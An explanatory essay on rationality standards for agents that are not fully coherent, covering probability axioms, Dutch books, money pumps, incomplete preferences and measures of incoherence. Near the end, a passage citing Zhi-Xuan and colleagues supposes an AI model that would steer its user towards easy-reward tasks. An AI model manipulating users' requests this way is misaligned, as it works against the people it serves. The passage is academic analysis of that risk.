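# Standards of Rationality for Agents That Are Not Fully Coherent

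## The coherent ideal and the agents that miss it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its standard version describes an ideal agent whose credences, or degrees of belief from 0 to 1, obey the axioms of probability. The agent's preferences are orderly enough that it always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Coherence is the usual name for this fit among an agent's attitudes. No human being or trained AI system is fully coherent, so philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for standards by which one imperfect agent can count as more rational than another.

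### The two halves of the ideal

Credences should satisfy three axioms. First, no credence is below zero. However sure you are that the shop has closed, you cannot have less than no confidence that it is open. Second, a proposition that has to be true gets credence 1, so you should be certain that the shop is either open or not open. Third, if two propositions cannot both be true, your credence that one or the other is true should be the sum of your credences in each. If you have credence 0.3 that your keys are in your coat and 0.5 that they are in the car, you should have credence 0.8 that they are in one of those places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says that credences over a set of rival possibilities should be non-negative and sum to 1. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* uses as its example the special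 case that credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out axioms for preferences over prospects, which are lists of consequences with a probability attached to each. The axioms go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

- Completeness: of any two prospects you prefer one or are indifferent between them, as a diner can rank any two dishes on the menu or call them a tie.
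- Transitivity: if you like P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then you like P at least as much as R, so a person who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water does not rank water above tea.
- Independence: if you like P at least as much as Q, you still do after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing, so a tea drinker prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".
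- Continuity: if you prefer P to Q and Q to R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to you as Q for certain, so some chance of tea, with water otherwise, is worth just as much to the tea drinker as a sure cup of coffee.

Continuity shows where the numbers come from. Give tea the value 1 and water the value 0. If a sure coffee is exactly as good to you as a 70 per cent chance of tea with water otherwise, then coffee has the value 0.7. Independence then allows the values to combine by simple weighting, so an even chance of tea or coffee comes to 0.85. In general, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on consequences such that the agent likes P at least as much as Q exactly when V(P) is at least V(Q), where

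V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice of scale on a thermometer. The agent need not have had any of these numbers in mind. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that the theorem starts from a pattern of preferences and shows that we can represent anyone with that pattern as having numerical beliefs and desires.

Not everyone accepts all four axioms, so calling a departure from them a mistake is open to dispute. Completeness has the weakest claim to be a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent has and does not oblige it to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other axioms. A person violates continuity if they rank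 one good infinitely above another and would give up no chance of the first for any amount of the second. Independence fits people's actual choices least well, and their aversion to risk and to unknown odds has led to a series of rival theories that all drop it.

Transitivity looks like the safest axiom, and the experimental evidence that people violate it is weaker than it seems. The axiom concerns preferences at one moment, while many of the experiments compare choices made at different moments, and people change their minds. Choosing intransitively over time can even be useful. The food a foraging animal sees now can indicate what will soon appear or disappear, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which an animal that chooses intransitively for this reason gets the most food.

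### Why real agents miss it

The most demanding axiom requires an agent to have credence 1 in every proposition that has to be true. Every theorem of mathematics has to be true, so a coherent agent has credence 1 in every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one already accepts. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the philosopher Julia Staffel's book on degrees of rationality, gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.5 in an unproven theorem. That credence is incoherent if the theorem is true, but it doesn't seem unreasonable.

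The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, saw the problem in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the axioms, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage concluded that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". He wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected but could not prove that the attempt would lead to paradox.

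The replies to Savage differ widely. The statistician I. J. Good changed what the uncertainty is about. He imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and tells you only part of what he knows, and your doubts about the accomplice can be perfectly coherent. The device is clever, but it replaces the original question with a guessing game. Bruno de Finetti proposed counting as possible only those states of affairs that a finite procedure could check. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the ideal unchanged, accepted that the bettor deviates from it, and introduced an index of how incoherent she is.

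Besides their logical limits, real agents consider too few hypotheses. An agent that learns by shifting credence among hypotheses needs to have the right one under consideration, and real agents consider only a few. A doctor who has never heard of a disease gives it no credence, and no test result will make her suspect it until she learns that it exists. Agents also have limited time, and a full set of credences over just thirty yes-or-no questions has to cover every possible combination of answers, of which there can be over a billion (2³⁰).

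Not all human incoherence comes from hard problems. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a young woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 80 per cent of participants judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This judgment is incoherent because a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts, which people can see without a long computation.

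Learned agents, such as large language models, add a different kind of difficulty because their behaviour comes from training and they have no written-down beliefs or utility function to look up. A hand-written program has rules we can read, and *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) traces such a program's irrationality to those rules, whereas a system that learns from human data also picks up human biases. People don't have readable rules either, but they can report what they believe, notice conflicts and repair them, and we have long practice in judging when to trust their reports. A language model will also answer questions about what it believes, but training shaped those answers along with the rest of its output, so we need separate evidence of what they reveal.

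Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that language models can look irrational without failing at the goals of their training, because testers judge them by other measures. A model trained to continue human text may be doing so very well when it repeats the common answer to the Linda problem. Whether it has also made an error about probability depends on whether its output expresses a credence.

### Two complaints, and the machinist

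No actual agent is fully coherent, which raises two objections to using coherence as a standard of rationality. The first is that nobody can be obliged to do what nobody can do. The second is that the axioms alone sort agents only into coherent and incoherent, so calling every actual agent "irrational" doesn't distinguish between them. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, sets out both objections and argues that they reinforce each other. An unreachable standard would be easier to accept if it at least separated small departures from large ones. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, draws the practical conclusion that if all the benefit comes from full coherence, which we cannot reach, there is no point in getting closer to it.

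The classic reply comes from Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*. He grants that coherence is not an absolute requirement, but argues that an unattainable ideal still bears on what we should think of real agents, as long as it defines a structure that relates the imperfect to the perfect and makes sense of the idea of a better approximation. Similarly, a machinist turning a piston on a lathe can never cut a perfect cylinder, because the tool wears and the metal is uneven. She still measures her work against the cylinder, and a piston that is out of round by a hundredth of a millimetre is better than one that is out by a tenth.

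One reply to the objection that nobody ought to do what nobody can is to treat the ideal as a standard for judging results, which need not also be an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine what counts as correct addition for both children and adults, but they would be a bad way to teach it, because advice has to take account of what the pupil can do.

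The complaint about uninformative verdicts is harder to meet, because the machinist can measure how round a piston is and has reason to think that a rounder one runs better. A theory of rationality first needs a measure of how far credences are from coherence and a reason to think that being closer is better. Zynda begins to supply the measure with a theory that allows for incoherent belief functions and orders belief functions from less to more coherent.

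Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, objects that there is sometimes no ideal agent to compare yourself with. To judge how far your credences are from ideal, you must compare them with those of an ideal agent who has the same evidence. Suppose you took part in the Linda experiment, gave the common answer, and then read the paper about the experiment. You now know that you violated a rule of probability, so you sensibly become more cautious about such problems and ask others for help. An ideal agent cannot know this about itself, because it would be false. So no ideal agent has your evidence. The objection has force against anyone who wants to approximate everything that an ideal reasoner does. As Daoust allows, it is much weaker against approximating coherence alone. Whether credences obey the probability axioms does not depend on the agent's evidence, so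 the distance from that ideal still makes sense. Most other ideals of rational belief do depend on evidence, and the problem remains for them.

### Four questions about one agent

Asking how rational an agent is can mean asking whether its attitudes fit together, whether they fit the evidence, whether it reasoned well, or whether it achieves its goals. Philosophers use "structural rationality" for the fit among an agent's attitudes and "substantive rationality" for the proper response to reasons, including evidence. In Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Sam has decisive evidence that Megan is guilty but believes that she is not, which is a substantive fault. If he believes both that she is guilty and that she is innocent, he also has a structural fault.

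An observer can identify a structural fault in an agent's beliefs without taking a view on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he should not hold both. This is a large part of why coherence is appealing as a test for learned agents. Nobody has read all of a large language model's training data, so it is difficult to say what its evidence supports. But anyone can see when two of its answers conflict, and the conflict is a structural fault if both answers express what the system believes.

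However, a conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both have perfectly coherent credences, as Konek points out, and only the forecaster's are worth acting on. A belief also gains no support from other unsupported beliefs. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. It would be incoherent for him to believe that he cannot fly, but he has no good reason to believe that he can.

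Conversely, the evidence can permit each of a person's credences even though they are jointly incoherent. Suppose the evidence is vague enough to permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in some proposition, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its negation. Someone who has 0.61 in the proposition and 0.4 in the negation has permitted credences that sum to 1.01.

The two standards can also conflict. Daoust imagines Anna, who knows that the chance of P is 0.6 but cannot get her credence in P below 0.8. Coherence requires her credence in not-P to be 0.2, but the chance of not-P is 0.4. If we penalise her by the squared distance of each credence from the truth, her expected penalty is 0.52 with the incoherent pair (0.8 and 0.4) and 0.56 with the coherent one (0.8 and 0.2). If she could move both credences, she would do better still with 0.6 and 0.4, for an expected penalty of 0.48. The case depends on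 her credence in P being stuck, but we should expect imperfect agents to have stuck credences.

Good reasoning, which the economist Herbert Simon called procedural rationality, is a separate matter. A student who makes two mistakes in a sum that cancel out gets the right answer but has reasoned badly. Savage's bettor, who decides that the digit of π is not worth computing, has reasoned well but remains incoherent. Success is different from both coherence and good reasoning. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois eats fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She falls ill, but she has done nothing irrational. Conversely, a man who irrationally stakes his life savings on a horse may win.

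Some philosophers, including Broome, reserve the word "rational" for structural rationality. Others hold that structural and substantive rationality are the same, or that one reduces to the other. The usual view in epistemology is that ignoring one's evidence is irrational, however coherent one's beliefs are. Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "rational", and the cases above differ however that is settled.

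A simple example keeps the questions distinct. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. These sum to 1.2, so the agent is incoherent, and a bookmaker could offer it a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose whatever the weather. The agent could restore coherence by lowering both credences to 0.5, or by keeping one and cutting the other to 0.4. The axioms do not favour any of these repairs, but evidence may. Konek discusses a similar case in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of heads, and has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, but given what he knows he should move to 0.2 and 0.8. Likewise, if a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, the agent's credence in rain was already right and only the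 other needs to change. The agent may have arrived at both credences sensibly, from two different forecasts that it never compared. It can also act successfully despite its incoherence, as it does if it takes an umbrella and stays dry in the rain.

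## Why incoherence counts as a fault

Incoherence is usually considered a fault because it exposes an agent to needless loss. According to this argument, an incoherent agent would accept every trade in some series that leaves it worse off overall. Such a series is called a Dutch book if it exploits the agent's credences and a money pump if it exploits its preferences. A rational agent can't be exploited this way, the argument concludes, so a rational agent is coherent.

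### How the losses arise

If the agent with credence 0.6 both in rain and in no rain treats its credences as fair betting prices, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together pay a dollar, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If its credences summed to 0.8 instead, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect the dollar. It is a theorem that a bookmaker can construct bets that guarantee an agent a loss exactly when the agent's credences violate the probability axioms.

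The Dutch book theorem does not show that an agent's credences determine the prices at which they will bet. A person can be 60 per cent confident of rain and still refuse to gamble. The bets are better read as evidence of a conflict that exists before anyone bets, since the incoherent agent values a certain dollar at $1.20 when it is split into two tickets, exactly one of which will pay. Another argument for coherent credences concerns their accuracy and does not involve bets.

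In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of incoherent preferences. A new professor in 1955 has a dean with three contracts, for a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige costs her only a little salary. But she prefers assistant to full, because it pays a lot more. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean offers her the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship again. Each time, she pays him $20 to switch to the contract she prefers. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

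### Looking ahead

The dean's scheme works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. Suppose the first two swaps are free and only the third, back to the full professorship, costs $20. A professor who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the end. At the third offer she would pay, because she prefers the full professorship less $20 to the associate post. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the full professorship less $20, and she prefers the assistant post she would already hold. So she accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

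Gustafsson concedes this and changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. She would accept the last offer, so refusing the middle one would leave her with the assistant post. She prefers the associate post to that, so she would accept the middle offer. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. If differences of a penny don't change her preferences, a longer series of the same kind would make her pay more than a million dollars at the first step.

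The same device works against someone who violates independence. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, but you prefer "coffee on heads, water on tails" to "tea on heads, water on tails", and you hold the coffee gamble. A dealer asks for a penny to leave you alone. If you refuse and the coin lands heads, he will offer you tea for your coffee, and you know that you would accept. Refusing therefore gives you the tea gamble, which you like less, so you pay a penny to keep what you already had. Against someone who violates continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Someone who would not accept any chance of death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove such a chance, however small. This is not quite a pump because she gets a reduction in risk for her money, though that reduction can be arbitrarily small.

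### Does it matter if nobody offers the trades?

Few people will ever meet a dean like this one, but Gustafsson thinks that is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. In his view, the possible loss reveals a defect that cyclic preferences have even if the loss never happens. He does not claim that such preferences tend to have bad effects. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument gives an agent that will never face the trades no practical reason to spend effort on repairing its preferences.

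When an agent controls valuable resources, other people stand to gain by finding trades that exploit any incoherence in its choices. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that competition explains why nobody can pump resources out of such agents, but sees no equally compelling reason why these agents would never pass up a free gain.

The difference between paying for nothing and missing a gain also matters for the objection that even coherent agents lose if the offers never end. Suppose a dealer keeps offering you more money. You can stop at any time and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must hand it all back and pay a fee. Each new offer looks worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that if you look ahead, you cannot be rationally required to accept them all, because accepting the first would then amount to choosing the fee. You will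 still miss a gain, since wherever you stop, you could have had more. So he counts it as irrational to pay for what you could have kept, but he does not count it as irrational to miss a gain.

### Sticking to a plan

A more natural way out is to resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this idea and rejects them all. If the professor still prefers the assistant post when the last offer comes, refusing it means choosing against her own preference at that moment. If her resolution changes her preferences, she escapes only by giving up the cycle, and so concedes that something was wrong with it. If her resolution makes her unable to accept later offers, she has a power to bind herself that the original problem did not include, and the dean could charge her for using it.

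Perhaps she simply cares about keeping her resolutions, and so prefers "full professorship, resolution kept" to "assistant post, resolution broken". Gustafsson replies that her reasons for the resolution no longer apply by the last offer, and that caring about keeping it for its own sake is irrational. He admits that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, since it limits what a person may rationally care about. Some such limit is unavoidable, because if any difference in history could make two outcomes different, an agent could redescribe any series of choices as consistent. But someone who thinks it reasonable to value keeping one's word will not find his reply conclusive.

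### Preferences with gaps

In the remaining version, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon the plan. This does not help the professor, who prefers to abandon hers, but it matters a great deal for agents with incomplete preferences.

Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If it doesn't, she has a gap in her preferences, which violates completeness. Now suppose she has the egg and the dollar, and a dealer offers her the album for both. She may well accept, since she has no preference between them. If he then offers her the egg alone for the album, her preferences don't forbid that trade either. After both trades she has the egg without the dollar, although she prefers the egg with it.

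Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. After giving up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps B, without having to decide how the egg compares with the album.

She also never has to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she turned down X, and the policy now bars her from Y because she likes Y less than X. That leaves only Z, which she likes even less than Y. By transitivity, she also likes Z less than X. Everything at the second stage was therefore worse than X, so with foresight she would have kept X.

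Gustafsson agrees that the two-step series does not force a loss. He thinks her mistake is the first swap, because it risks A-minus and cannot bring her anything she prefers to A. He turns this into a general rule of caution and uses the rule to build a series that does force a loss:

- The dealer asks for $1 to go away and leave her the egg.
- If she refuses, he asks for $2 to go away.
- If she refuses again, he offers the album for the egg.
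- If she refuses that, he offers the album less a dollar for the egg.

She might take either item at the last offer. Refusing the album one step earlier could therefore leave her with the album less a dollar and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so by the rule of caution she should accept it. At the second offer, she might pay the $2 or wait for the album, since she has no preference between those results. Refusing at the start could therefore cost her $2 and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she pays the dollar.

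Thornley's policy makes it safe for the agent to refuse at the start. After turning down the whole album, she would not accept the album less a dollar, and after refusing to pay $1, she would not pay $2.

The money-pump argument therefore depends on whether options that she has already turned down may affect what she chooses later. In a forum comment on a policy of this kind, Gustafsson argues that they may not. When she chooses between B and A-minus, A is no longer available and she prefers neither remaining option to the other, so he thinks she has no reason to rule out A-minus. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since she could also avoid them by completing her preferences. He is right, but if both remedies work, the threat of a money pump does not show that she must complete her preferences either. Only his principle that forgone options are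 irrelevant decides between the two remedies.

### The dispute about coherence theorems

Thornley disputed the claim, often made by writers on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

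Thornley examined the theorems that people cited and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their axioms to a utility function but does not concern losses. The Dutch book results do concern losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

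One critic replied that two quick money pumps could supply the missing assumptions. A trader can pump money from an agent with cyclic preferences, and where an agent has no preference, the trader can swap its goods in whichever direction completes a cycle. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is less than transitivity requires, and that his policy blocks the second. The critic also compared his example to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete, whereas his agent prefers A to A-minus and can be as powerful as you like.

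Another commenter pointed out, and Thornley agreed, that he had replaced one assumption about preferences with several others, about foresight, advance knowledge of the trades and adherence to a policy. The commenter also thought that an agent with a gap hardly differs from one that maximises expected utility. Thornley accepted this for a single gap, but an agent can have many gaps and may then behave quite differently. Thornley seems right about what the cited theorems prove. People have continued to look for better theorems, and *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) offers one for a simplified setting in which the current state and the agent's action fully determine what happens next.

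### What incoherence costs people

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, and none showed a person being continually exploited.

They also searched for evidence that preference reversals cost people money. In a well-known example, one bet offers a 35/36 chance to win $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the other offers an 11/36 chance to win $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A trader can sell such a person the second bet at her higher price, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy the first back at her lower price. Of 1,036 articles on reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether people lost money through them. In one of the four, a third of participants'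 choices were reversals at first, and the rate fell below 5 per cent after nine rounds of such trading.

Arkes and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none. Their four experiments also support the money pump argument more than their conclusion suggests. Traders could take money from inconsistent participants, and in most of the experiments the participants responded by becoming more consistent. The results do count against the idea that incoherent people keep losing money.

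They have a stronger case that coherent beliefs are no more accurate than incoherent ones. In a study of 125 academics, nearly all economists, the consistency of people's beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that good rules can produce incoherent choices. Foragers can gain from intransitive choices when food comes and goes, and so can foragers that must also avoid predators. In one model of foraging under predation, over a wide range of energy reserves, the animal does best by choosing patch B over patch A, C over B, and A over C. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. He follows the sensible rule of not taking the last piece, but his choices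 look inconsistent because the second apple should not affect whether he prefers an apple to nothing.

A defender of coherence can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes for a guest who cares about manners. Gustafsson's own theory allows this, since it treats outcomes as different whenever a person may rationally prefer one to the other. The guest's choices then don't violate the axioms, but this also means that nobody can show he is incoherent from his choices alone.

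### Which way to become coherent

An agent may accept that it should change but not know in which direction. Katja Grace defends the link between coherence and the pursuit of goals in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), but she has also raised a problem for it. Suppose a man values an apple at both $1 and $2. He is content to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, so by his own valuations he is no worse off after losing a dollar. If he repeats the trades, any sum of money is as good to him as any other. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to him, it is worth both one apple and two, so his valuations of bread are inconsistent too. He might approve of becoming more coherent, but he could as easily approve of becoming less so. Grace notes that slightly incoherent people do not seem indifferent to everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time.

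Money pump arguments partly answer this by assuming that the agent prefers more money to less, other things equal. That preference gives the agent a reason to avoid the pump, but no reason to choose one way of avoiding it over another. The professor, for example, could break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that expected utility should not be the norm for AI systems. They agree with Thornley about completeness, and add that for many utility functions no agent could feasibly compute the choices that the axioms require. This is a stronger objection to using coherence as an instruction than to using it as a standard for judging results. They also note that one can infer little about an agent's behaviour from its coherence, because even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility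 function.

They see a positive use for gaps as well. Imagine an AI assistant that gets a reward R(s, c) for reaching state s while working on task c, and that values a whole history by the total

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

An AI assistant that is rewarded for completing tasks and has complete preferences has an incentive to steer its user towards tasks with easy rewards. If it instead had complete preferences about how to carry out any given schedule of tasks, but none between schedules, it would have no reason to manipulate the user's requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such gaps in preferences into a system at scale.

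### Which incoherence is a fault, and for whom

The case against cyclic preferences holds up well for any agent that knows which trades are coming, cares about what it pays, and has no reasonable concern for how the offers unfold. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are a fault for a similar reason, because the agent can see that they conflict without further information.

Ignorance of mathematics is different, because a bookmaker can reliably take money from someone with credence 0.5 in an unproven theorem only if he knows that the theorem is true. Gustafsson himself holds that losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The same applies when Savage's bettor bets on the remote digit of π.

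Gaps in preference can harm an agent that forgets what it has turned down or cannot foresee its offers, because it may start with A and end up with A-minus. They are harmless for an agent that can follow Thornley's policy, unless Gustafsson is right that the policy is irrational. Violations of independence are harder to judge because the arguments against them need further assumptions. The money pump against the tea drinker also assumes that only the options still open matter, and Gustafsson's argument for the stronger form of the axiom that expected utility theory needs also assumes completeness.

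An agent's inconsistency sometimes harms someone else. In a study that Arkes and colleagues describe, 27 judges, law professors and other jurists assessed rape cases that depended on a DNA match. Forty-five per cent of them found the defendant guilty when the files gave the reliability of the match as conditional probabilities, and 32 per cent did when the files gave the same information as numbers of people.

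## Degrees of incoherence in belief

An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses 20 cents to a bookmaker who sells it a one-dollar ticket on each. If both credences were 0.501, it would lose only a fifth of a cent. The second pair seems much closer to coherence, but the bookmaker can take 20 cents from that agent too by selling it a hundred tickets of each kind. So the size of a loss measures incoherence only if something limits the size of the bets. Another approach ignores bets and measures how much the agent would have to change its credences to become coherent.

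### Loss per dollar staked

*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides an agent's guaranteed loss by the size of the bets that produce it. The agent's degree of incoherence is the largest such ratio that a bookmaker could achieve.

Suppose the size of a bet is the amount the ticket pays if it wins, and the bookmaker has one dollar's worth of tickets to sell to the agent whose credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6. He sells s dollars' worth on rain and 1 − s on no rain, and collects 60 cents however he divides them. He pays out s if it rains and 1 − s if it stays dry, so his profit is 0.6 − s in the first case and s − 0.4 in the second. His guaranteed profit is the smaller of these, which is largest when s is 0.5. He is then guaranteed 10 cents, so the agent's degree of incoherence is 0.1.

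Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, writes the general calculation as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The agent has credences p₁ to pₙ in n events, and the bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ on each, which is positive if he buys a ticket from the agent and negative if he sells one. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in state of the world j, and 0 if it does not. The bookmaker looks for the stakes with the best worst case:

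L(p) = max over b of min over j of [b₁(e₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(eₙⱼ − pₙ)], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

L(p) is zero exactly when the credences are coherent. Calculating it requires only the agent's credences and the logical relations between the events, so we can do it without knowing which events occur. However, the amount of computation grows with the number of possible states, which doubles with each logically independent yes-or-no question.

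Other measures of the size of the bets are also reasonable. If we divide by the largest single stake instead of the total, the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.2. We could also divide by the money that one side must set aside to cover its possible losses. The agent risks 60 cents on each of the two one-dollar tickets and the bookmaker risks 40, so the agent's loss of 20 cents is a sixth of the $1.20 the agent sets aside and a quarter of the 80 cents the bookmaker sets aside. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), an earlier paper by the same authors, used only measures of this last kind.

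Measures that divide the loss by the money set aside can give very different credences the same score. Someone with credence 0.01 that two and two make five would pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true, and someone with credence 0.99 would pay 99 cents. Both would lose everything they set aside for the bet, so both have a degree of incoherence of 1, while someone with zero credence has a degree of 0. Dividing by the $1 stake instead gives the two bettors more sensible scores of 0.01 and 0.99. Schervish and colleagues conclude that measures based on the stake seem to have better mathematical properties, though they continue to use all the measures.

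Schervish and colleagues' method also applies to people who never state a credence. Suppose a statistician has to decide from one noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and mistakes either way are equally bad. She follows the common rule of allowing a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting 0, however precise her instrument is. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, this policy is best for someone who began with credence 0.76 that the quantity is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone who began with 0.67. An instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity, so her choices conflict. They calculate that an opponent could exploit the conflict to take up to 8.3 per cent of what she sets aside.

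### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

Zynda's own ordering of belief functions depends on which parts of them are exactly coherent. As he acknowledged, this is hard on someone whose credences are all very slightly off, since very little of what she believes is exactly coherent. Staffel and her co-author Glauber De Bona use numerical distance instead. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, define the incoherence of a set of credences c as

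I(c) = min {d(c, c*) : c* is coherent},

where d is some measure of distance. In words, we look through all the coherent credences in the same propositions and find the distance to the nearest.

In the rain example, the coherent pairs are those that sum to 1. If d is the sum of the squared differences, the nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5. Each credence is off by 0.1, so d is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If d is instead the sum of the absolute differences (the Manhattan distance), the distance to that pair is 0.2, and 0.6 and 0.4 is equally near, since changing one credence by 0.2 counts the same as changing both by 0.1.

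De Bona and Staffel report that, in general, if no single stake may exceed one dollar, the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee, in dollars, equals the Manhattan distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The rain agent is 0.2 away from coherence, so it loses 20 cents.

Similarly, under Andrews's measure, which limits the total stake, the largest guaranteed loss equals the smallest x such that the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than x. For the rain agent, x is 0.1. A limit on the bets therefore corresponds to a way of measuring distance, so the choice between bets and distances matters less than it first seems.

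### Different measures, different rankings

The choice of limit does matter. Suppose Ruth has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 in rain and no rain, and coherent credences about whether her train will be late. Owen has credences of 0.58 and 0.58 on both questions. Which of them is more incoherent depends on the measure:

| Measure | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss per dollar of total stake | 0.10 | 0.08 |
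| Guaranteed loss with each stake capped at a dollar (Manhattan distance) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Squared distance | 0.02 | 0.0256 |

A bookmaker with one dollar's worth of tickets to sell can make 8 cents from Owen on either question, or the same amount by dividing the tickets between them. Owen's second conflict therefore adds nothing to his score on the first measure. He would get the same score with credences of 0.58 and 0.58 on each of a thousand questions. On the other two measures, each conflict adds to the total.

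Loss per dollar of total stake helps find an agent's worst conflict, but it does not change when she reduces only her lesser conflicts. That is a serious drawback if Ruth is trying to become more coherent. Staffel favours the measure that caps each stake separately, which counts all of Ruth's conflicts. However, adding a new credence can never reduce the distance to coherence, so people with more opinions will tend to score worse. Two people can be compared fairly only if they have credences in the same propositions.

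Someone can also use these measures to form a new opinion before repairing her old ones. De Bona and Staffel explain that she can always keep her Manhattan distance unchanged by choosing a new credence that fits some nearest coherent set. Suppose the rain agent forms a credence in "rainy or cold". The nearest coherent credences in rain run from 0.4 to 0.6, so a new credence of 0.4 adds no incoherence, while 0.3 would raise the distance from 0.2 to 0.3.

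The first of these results is hard to accept. The agent has credence 0.6 in rain, so a credence of 0.4 in "rainy or cold" looks like a second mistake. This mistake adds nothing to the measure because the bookmaker can sell only one dollar's worth of rain tickets, and he has already used them to exploit the first. The mistake does increase the squared distance, because the single nearest pair gives rain a credence of 0.5, which is still above 0.4.

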